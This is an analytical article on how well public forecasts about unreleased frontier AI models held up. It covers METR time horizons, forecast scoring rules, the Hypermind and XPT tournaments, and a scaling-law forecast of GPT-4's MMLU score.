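# How well public predictions made before frontier model releases held up

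## What makes a prediction about an unreleased model possible to score?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them, and new ones come out every few months. Since about 2021, researchers, professional forecasters, skeptics and the companies themselves have publicly predicted what the next models would and would not do. A pre-release prediction is a dated public statement about a model's abilities or effects, made before the model or the relevant result was public. These predictions cover test scores, dangers, revenue and jobs.

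Some predictions about unreleased models can't be graded even after release, because no fact could settle them. For the rest, the grade depends on which measure the grader picks and how the grader treats near misses.

### Benchmarks and saturation

The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. For years the standard one was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93% on it, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. A benchmark is called saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that people can no longer use it to tell models apart. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, then co-wrote a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. When it was released in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%.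 Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%.

A low opening score like that 13.4% is partly an artifact of how the benchmark was built. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problems in Humanity's Last Exam were filtered against the best models of the day. A benchmark built this way looks nearly impossible at first, whatever the models can do elsewhere, so the opening score alone is a misleading basis for a forecast.

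### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure called the time horizon that could compare models released years apart. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR estimates the model succeeds 50% of the time (or 80%, for a stricter version).

METR began with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a financial backtesting tool run 30 times faster with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. AI models then attempted each task several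 times.

The next step is a curve for each model. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model, so that the passes and failures it actually observed come out as probable as possible. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Take a model with h of four hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ a lot in how far anyone can rely on them.

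People often misread a model's time horizon. It measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works on its own, and models usually finish these tasks much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with automatic scoring. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

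In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it was then using. Estimating a model's time horizon, h, requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and the suite had few of those left for the best models. It had grown to about 230 tasks, but none took a person more than 30 hours. In January METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but in its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

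Estimates of long time horizons are imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR instead counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the estimate fell from about 12 hours to nine, even though this change improved the model's results. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

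The human task times used to calculate METR's time horizons are also uncertain. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. METR found that when its researchers estimated a task's length without timing anyone, 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts of how fast horizons grow can therefore be scored much more reliably than forecasts of a particular model's horizon, though forecasts about particular models get more attention.

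METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks, so it can measure more capable models. However, its measurements are less certain because the human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

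### Numbers, probabilities, plain claims and scenarios

A prediction needs four things to be graded fairly: the date the forecaster made it, a threshold or quantity, a named source for the outcome, and a deadline. How many of these a prediction includes depends a good deal on its form.

A numerical forecast can supply everything needed for scoring. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, meaning that Cotra thought a higher value as likely as a lower one. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40. A grader can measure how far the result is from the median and check whether it falls between those percentiles, as about 60% of results should across many such forecasts. Even a forecast this well specified is hard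 to score when the measurement is uncertain. By March, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is wider than Cotra's range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so nobody could say with confidence whether that model's time horizon was above or below 15 hours, or above or below 40.

Even with a perfect measurement, the size of a miss depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader case that no available measure of AI ability has equal steps, so that a small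 gain in a benchmark score may be a giant leap in ability, or the reverse. (The same trouble returns with GPT-4, as a dispute over percentage error and error rate.)

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance that some model scores above 90% on a named test by 31 December. Its wording must be exact enough that two strangers would agree on the resolution, which is the decision about what the outcome was, ideally made by rules set in advance. A single 70% forecast is never right or wrong by itself, so graders need many forecasts.

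A yes/no prediction without a probability can be marked right or wrong, but the result doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The prediction failed, but the report gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether it was made with 55% or 99% confidence. Being wrong at 99% would have been a much worse mistake.

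Scenarios are the hardest predictions to grade. *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative of AI racing toward superintelligence, makes dozens of linked claims. If ten claims each have an 80% chance of being right and are independent, all ten come true only 11% of the time, so some failures are to be expected and prove little. A grader has to pick out individual claims and find evidence to check them against. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the 80% time horizons implied by the scenario with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work, and found the scenario's figures more than 110 times longer. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer than the two companies' figures. Naam treats this as a refutation of the forecasts. It may equally show that a prediction should name the test used to score it, since an unspecified forecast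 of "tasks of several hours" could be right on METR's suite and badly wrong for office work.

A prediction can be hard to score when the outcome depends on human judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, yet METR also rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. If someone had predicted in 2025 that models would design adequate evaluations by late 2026, a grader could mark the prediction right or wrong depending on which of these two judgments they used.

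### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, also averaged over all questions. Lower is again better, and always saying 50% scores 0.69.

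Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has chance q but states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so shading the number up to sound bold or down to sound careful makes the expected score worse.

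Here is an invented example with two forecasters, Ada and Ben, and five questions about a model that has not come out yet.

| Event | Happened? | Ada | Ada's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 90% on a mathematics test | Yes | 99% | 0.0001 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Scores above 80% on a coding test | Yes | 99% | 0.0001 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Has a time horizon above eight hours | Yes | 99% | 0.0001 | 70% | 0.09 |
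| Tops a public ranking of chatbots | Yes | 99% | 0.0001 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Is on sale in Europe on launch day | No | 99% | 0.9801 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.196** | | **0.178** |

Ada was on the right side of four questions and Ben of only three, but Ben has the better Brier score. Ada's one miss added as much to the total squared error as 9,801 hits at the same confidence would have. The logarithmic score penalizes that miss more heavily, giving Ada 0.93 and Ben 0.53, where lower is better. Ada did better than someone who said 50% every time by the Brier score but worse by the logarithmic score, because a squared error can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty for a confident miss has no upper limit. Someone who had given Ada's wrong answer at 100% would have an infinite logarithmic score that no later predictions could improve.

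METR's curve fitting essentially uses the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The fitted curve treated success on trivially easy tasks as nearly certain, so a few failures on them could change the Opus 4.6 estimate a lot.

Good calibration doesn't by itself show skill. A third forecaster who gave all five events an 80% chance would be perfectly calibrated, because four of the five happened, and would beat both Ada and Ben with a Brier score of 0.16, despite having no idea which event would fail. If the European launch had gone ahead, Ada would have had a nearly perfect score, close to zero. With only five questions, a single launch decision can determine who looks like the best forecaster.

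### One release can settle many questions

The first four events in the table are also correlated, which makes the problem worse. Most of them will happen if the new model is very strong, and few will if it disappoints or is released after the deadline.

A single release can settle forecasts on several benchmarks at once. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles; and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

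Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten thresholds, and all ten will be met if one model ships by December and missed if it doesn't. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will still miss all ten one time in five. If the questions were independent, ten misses would be a one-in-ten-million event and a good reason to ignore the forecaster in future. For cases in between, statisticians use the rule of thumb that n questions whose outcomes have an average correlation r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. By this rule, ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry less information than two independent ones. Adding more forecasters doesn't help much either, because their results all depend on the same release.

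### How the grading rule changes a record

The State of AI Report is one of the few publications in the field that has graded its own forecasts every year. Nathan Benaich, whose firm, Air Street Capital, invests in AI companies, publishes it. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial means the direction was right but some condition wasn't met, such as the size of the event or the company behind the trend.

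For the forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses out of 69. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partials earn half credit, and 67% if they count as hits. The choice of grading rule matters far more for single years.

| What a partial earns | 2021 forecasts (4 hits, 0 partials, 4 misses) | 2025 forecasts (2 hits, 5 partials, 3 misses) | All 69 forecasts |
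|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 20% | 48% |
| Half credit | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| Full credit | 50% | 70% | 67% |

2025 was either one of the worst years on record or comfortably better than 2021, depending entirely on how five near misses are scored, and the forecasters themselves decided which misses were near. They admit this, tell readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", and publish a one-line justification with every verdict, which is more than most commentators do. Even so, an investor in the industry is still scoring predictions about it.

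This record contains no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score or check its calibration. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its calls concern unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well while telling readers nothing. This is fair, but it also means that the 48% has no natural benchmark. Judging whether it is good would require other people's forecasts on the same 69 questions. The breakdown by topic rests on even less data. The 38% for geopolitics, in a tally that stops at the 2024 forecasts, comes from one hit, one partial hit and two misses.

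A prediction also needs a deadline, because without one almost any forecast of growth in AI eventually comes true. The prediction of a $1 billion training run within twelve months came true only after that deadline, and the authors rightly accept that it was a miss.

### Other ways to get the score wrong

Vague wording is the most common reason a prediction can't be scored. "The next model will be a big step forward," for example, fits nearly any release. A quick test is to check whether any result would have contradicted the prediction. This test will matter for the skeptics' record.

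People who grade their own predictions are usually tempted to be generous, but not always. Cotra declared her January forecast much too conservative with ten months left before its deadline, though a stricter grader would have waited.

Inside information makes some forecasts look better than they are. A company that announces a target for a model already in testing is partly reporting a result. Employees, contractors and early testers may also know things that an outside forecaster does not, and a list of correct predictions doesn't show who had inside information. Companies can also influence the outcome. *How to game the METR plot* finds only 14 tasks in METR's data that are between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and points out that their topics were public. A developer could train on similar problems and raise its model's time horizon, perhaps without meaning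 to.

Any collection of old predictions, even a careful one, over-represents striking successes and failures because people remember them best. If 1,000 commentators each call five fifty-fifty questions by flipping a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Those 31 will get interviews, while most of the others won't mention their predictions again. People also repeat spectacular failures because they are fun to quote, and forget dull forecasts that were roughly right. The best protection is a list fixed in advance, such as a tournament's question set or a publication's complete run of yearly forecasts.

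Finally, the benchmark may change between the forecast and the result. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecast that was slightly too low in February could therefore be about right a month later, even though no model had changed. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming the test version in the prediction, provided that the old version can still measure the new model. METR's old version could not measure horizons above 16 hours.

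## What did forecasting tournaments expect of language models in 2021 and 2022?

Two sets of forecasting questions, both fixed in advance, cover the years before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the first in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The second is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In both, most forecasters greatly underestimated what language models would achieve.

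### The first forecasts on MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the four, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25% and OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 44%. MMLU's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics contests, without answer options. The best model scored 6.9% when MATH came out in early 2021.

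People disagree about how hard MATH is. The computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%, and Cotra and Piper (2023) estimate in *Language models surprised us* that most college-educated adults would get well under half the problems right. Matthew Barnett replied in a comment that many of the problems are routine, and that the students had one hour for 20 problems and no calculator. But forecasters in 2021 had a good reason to predict low scores, because MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

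| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, they had thought even a 20% score extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were much closer on the two vision benchmarks, though slightly too optimistic on one.

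Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. The median Hypermind forecast for accuracy on MATH in June 2025 was 52%, and he wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did.

The size of the MATH miss depends heavily on when Google published its paper on Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%. The paper came out on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, and the best published score until then was about 7%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast for that year would have been slightly too high. The later forecasts would still have been too low, since forecasters expected 21% in June 2023 and Minerva had nearly reached their 2025 figure three years early.

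Better pay and better software might have made the forecasters' miss smaller, but they would not have removed it. The prize money averaged about $80 per participant for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026 with no such limit on their ranges. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, meaning that they gave only a one-in-four chance of a higher score even four years later.

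### The second attempt

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, alongside those of Hypermind and Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' predictions. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains how he and his research group produced his numbers in about an hour.

The best score on MATH had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021, and the group first calculated that this pace would take it to 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so the group then assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. It also reached about 71% from a list of possible technical improvements. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised his median to 73%, closer to the Metaculus figure.

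For MMLU, the group considered what existing models could already do. The record was 67.5%, held by DeepMind's Chinchilla. Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, with 75% against Chinchilla's 54.9%, and these made up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with both sets of strengths would therefore score

67.5 + (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

In mid-2022, Hypermind's median forecast for the best score on the MMLU benchmark a year later was 72.5%. Jacob Steinhardt said at the time that this looked too low, and Google's Flan-PaLM passed it in October 2022 with 75.2%.

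| Median forecast for June 2023, as of July 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

The MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. His middle 50% for MMLU ran from 77% to 89%, so both scores were well within what he expected. In Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranks Metaculus first by a small margin, then himself, then the XPT's AI experts, then the XPT's superforecasters, with Hypermind last. (A superforecaster is a generalist selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments.)

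The order at the top and bottom of this ranking comes almost entirely from one score, GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, which was far outside Hypermind's range. On MATH, the July medians of Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind were all within six points of the result, and Steinhardt thinks Hypermind did better than he did because its range was narrower and still included the right answer.

The XPT groups' rankings are even less reliable. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt had no results to score. He used newer Metaculus forecasts for 2024 instead. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that MMLU performance would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a level they had thought only 5% likely to be exceeded. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chance was 30%. This was a reasonable stopgap, but it meant that the XPT groups were ranked third and fourth using forecasts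 from Metaculus, which was itself ranked first. The XPT's own results later put the two groups in the same order.

The 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. The paper also reported a score about ten points higher, from a better way of choosing among many attempted answers, but the question's rules excluded it because the method used disallowed training data. If that score had counted, Steinhardt and Metaculus would have underestimated progress on MATH as well. Readers later argued over a result of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code, since the human test takers had worked without calculators.

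Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had foreseen gains from larger and better-trained models but forgotten that new models would also learn from more data. He guesses that the largest single gain came from training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had allowed for a gain of that size from better step-by-step reasoning, but says he was probably thinking more of changes in how people use a finished model than of extra training. He calls his reasoning on MATH "good but not great" and notes that he has only two results to judge by.

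Cotra and Piper think machine learning researchers got better at forecasting language model progress between 2021 and 2022, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same conclusion from Steinhardt's results. The evidence is weak, because researchers made hardly any formal forecasts in 2021. Steinhardt based his low opinion of his colleagues' foresight on hallway conversations. The 2022 forecasts were written down, with some money at stake, by people who had chosen to take part. Researchers may have improved, or they may just be more careful when their forecasts are scored.

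### A forecaster who already knew the answer

A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's 2023 post that they had abstained from the MMLU question. They had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public".

At least one participant could have looked up the best MMLU score that others were estimating. Another commenter replied that insiders should trade on what they know, since that makes a prediction market more accurate. The participant disagreed, because early testers have promised to keep such information secret. Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% suggests that few insiders, if any, were influencing it.

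### Benchmarks were not the only surprise

Cotra and Piper also looked at predictions about practical tasks. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 group did reasonably well overall, though they expected somewhat faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language and programming. They thought AI would write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021. The 2022 group answered a few months before ChatGPT came out. They expected AI to take years to write a high school history essay, or to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, but it took months.

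The essay quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who both said that the new models had surprised them. The surveys are better evidence, because these statements came after the models and can't be scored as predictions.

By contrast, a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The analysis predates Minerva by a year, and the questions covered much more than language models.

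### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Most of the experts were recruited for their work on one of the risks in question, such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and then in groups. They earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. On questions about quantities, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

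By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The QuALITY benchmark tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
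| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. Treating each group's probability as a single forecast of a yes/no event gives these scores:

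| | Probability | Brier score, (1 − p)² | Logarithmic score, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The experts scored better, since lower is better, but both groups did far worse than if they had forecast 50%. Their Brier scores look similar because both are close to the maximum of 1. The logarithmic scores show the gap more clearly, differing by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 8.6/2.3, because the experts thought the event 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. This is only one question, and events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. The stronger evidence is that superforecasters gave the lower probability on all four questions, although a general surge in language models would affect all four at once.

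Both groups also badly underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a series overview from the Institute, the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was already wrong in 2023. Participants who gave low figures argued that costs had been stable at about $10 million for years, and that a shortage of training data would keep models small. The experts started with much higher figures, but discussion led them to lower these, which made their forecasts worse. Cotra and Piper singled out these forecasts in 2023, and Cotra predicted that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. A run eventually did cost that much, though too late for the State of AI Report's similar prediction, so the XPT's 2030 figures are already too low by a factor of more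 than five.

### Why the two groups tied overall

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

One reason is climate technology, where the experts' forecasts were further off.

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result in 2024 |
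|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters overestimated air capture 32-fold and the experts 60-fold, so the people who underestimated AI were not pessimistic about technology in general. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have seen something the superforecasters missed, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to be the field that changed a lot. Four AI questions and two climate questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

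The groups' scores also differed little on the rest of the questions. Many of these were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of dangerous weapons. A forecaster who gives such an event a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gives it 4% gets 0.0016. Including many questions like this makes forecasters' average scores more similar.

### Simple rules and the median forecast

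Individual participants in the XPT beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But they failed to beat either predicting no change or extending the current trend, neither of which requires any knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. If an unlikely event doesn't happen, "no change" was the perfect answer, and anyone who sensibly left a small chance of a disaster scored slightly worse. If a quantity moves slowly, its recent trend is hard to improve on. Neither condition held for MATH. In early 2022 both rules would have predicted a score near 7% for that June, because the published record had barely moved. A year after Minerva, "no change" would have been 19 points too low, while the straight-line trend that Steinhardt's group worked out would have been 15 points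 too high. (How trend lines have done on later AI models is a separate question, with much more data.)

Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th in a normal distribution. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median cancels errors that point in different directions. When nearly everyone is too low, as on the Olympiad question, the median is too low as well, and adding more forecasters who think alike won't fix it. The superforecasters' 2026 forecasts are a test of whether they corrected for this.

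### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The organizers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Domain experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

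Questions about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the XPT rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. A commenter on the Institute's overview noted that the people who did this best also gave the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe, and suggested that they might be better at predicting actual events. In 2023 this seemed to favor the superforecasters.

The resolved questions don't support either side. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. This isn't very surprising, because the accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a good score is little evidence that someone understands AI in particular. Extinction forecasts also depend on matters that none of the 38 questions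 tested, such as whether people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%.

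## How close were the predictions made for GPT-4?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, an outsider used published research to forecast its MMLU score. That forecast was too low. OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast a few of GPT-4's results, and those forecasts were very accurate. Users of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI, listed tasks they thought GPT-4 would fail, but many of their predictions were never properly tested.

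### From computing power to an exam score

Stephen McAleese posted *GPT-4 Predictions* on LessWrong in February 2023, about a month before GPT-4's release. The post relies on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past models, for calculating a model's loss from its size, training data and computing power. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better.

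McAleese first estimated computing power, guessing that OpenAI had run between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip doing 160 trillion operations a second. The middle of those ranges is about 5,500 chips for two and a half months. The median estimate was 5.63 × 10²⁴ operations, 18 times as many as GPT-3 needed.

McAleese then worked out how OpenAI would use that computing power. In 2022 DeepMind had found that developers get the lowest loss from a given amount of computing power by increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. By this rule GPT-3 was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on. McAleese therefore assumed that GPT-4 would have the same 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3 but would be trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 13 times as many.

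DeepMind's formula turns these two numbers into a loss. With N parameters and D tokens, it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited training data. For GPT-4 they were 0.061 and 0.122, and adding them to 1.69 gives a total loss of 1.873.

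Finally, McAleese plotted five earlier models' MMLU scores against their losses and fitted a straight line, in which each 0.01 drop in loss corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points.

| Model | Loss | MMLU score | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
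| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| **GPT-4 (forecast)** | **1.873** | | **78.9%** |

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. McAleese graded the forecast in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, which gives the predicted score as 79.4% rather than 78.9%. The discrepancy makes little difference, since both figures are at least 7 points too low.

The largest error was in the first step, estimating computing power. McAleese's retrospective compares the forecast of 5.63 × 10²⁴ with an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. A later Epoch AI table lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ and labels the figure low-precision. By either estimate, OpenAI used nearly four times as much computing power as McAleese expected, an outcome that had about a 5% chance under the forecast's ranges. Those ranges were probably too low from the start. McAleese mentions in the post that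 Microsoft had announced a 10,000-chip computer for OpenAI in 2020, but the forecast's middle value was only about half that many chips.

A better guess about computing power would have been enough to correct the forecast. DeepMind's tables, which McAleese used, suggest 280 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens for a budget of 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula then gives a loss of 1.834, and the fitted line gives an MMLU score of 86.9%, within a point of the real result. This is encouraging for the method, but the match may be partly luck, since OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data. The fitted line also can't be right in general, because it passes 100% at a loss of 1.77 and reaches 116% at the formula's minimum loss of 1.69.

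McAleese blames the low forecast mainly on ignoring improvements in algorithms. The retrospective also suggests that the same forecast could have been made almost as accurately in early 2021. This seems wrong, because the forecast uses the loss formula and Chinchilla's result, which both come from DeepMind's work in 2022. Waiting until February 2023 did not help much, since Steinhardt's median of 82%, from July 2022, was closer to the result.

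### Is an 8% error small?

McAleese's retrospective calls the MMLU forecast "fairly accurate", with a percentage error of

(86.4 − 79.4) / 86.4 = 8.1%.

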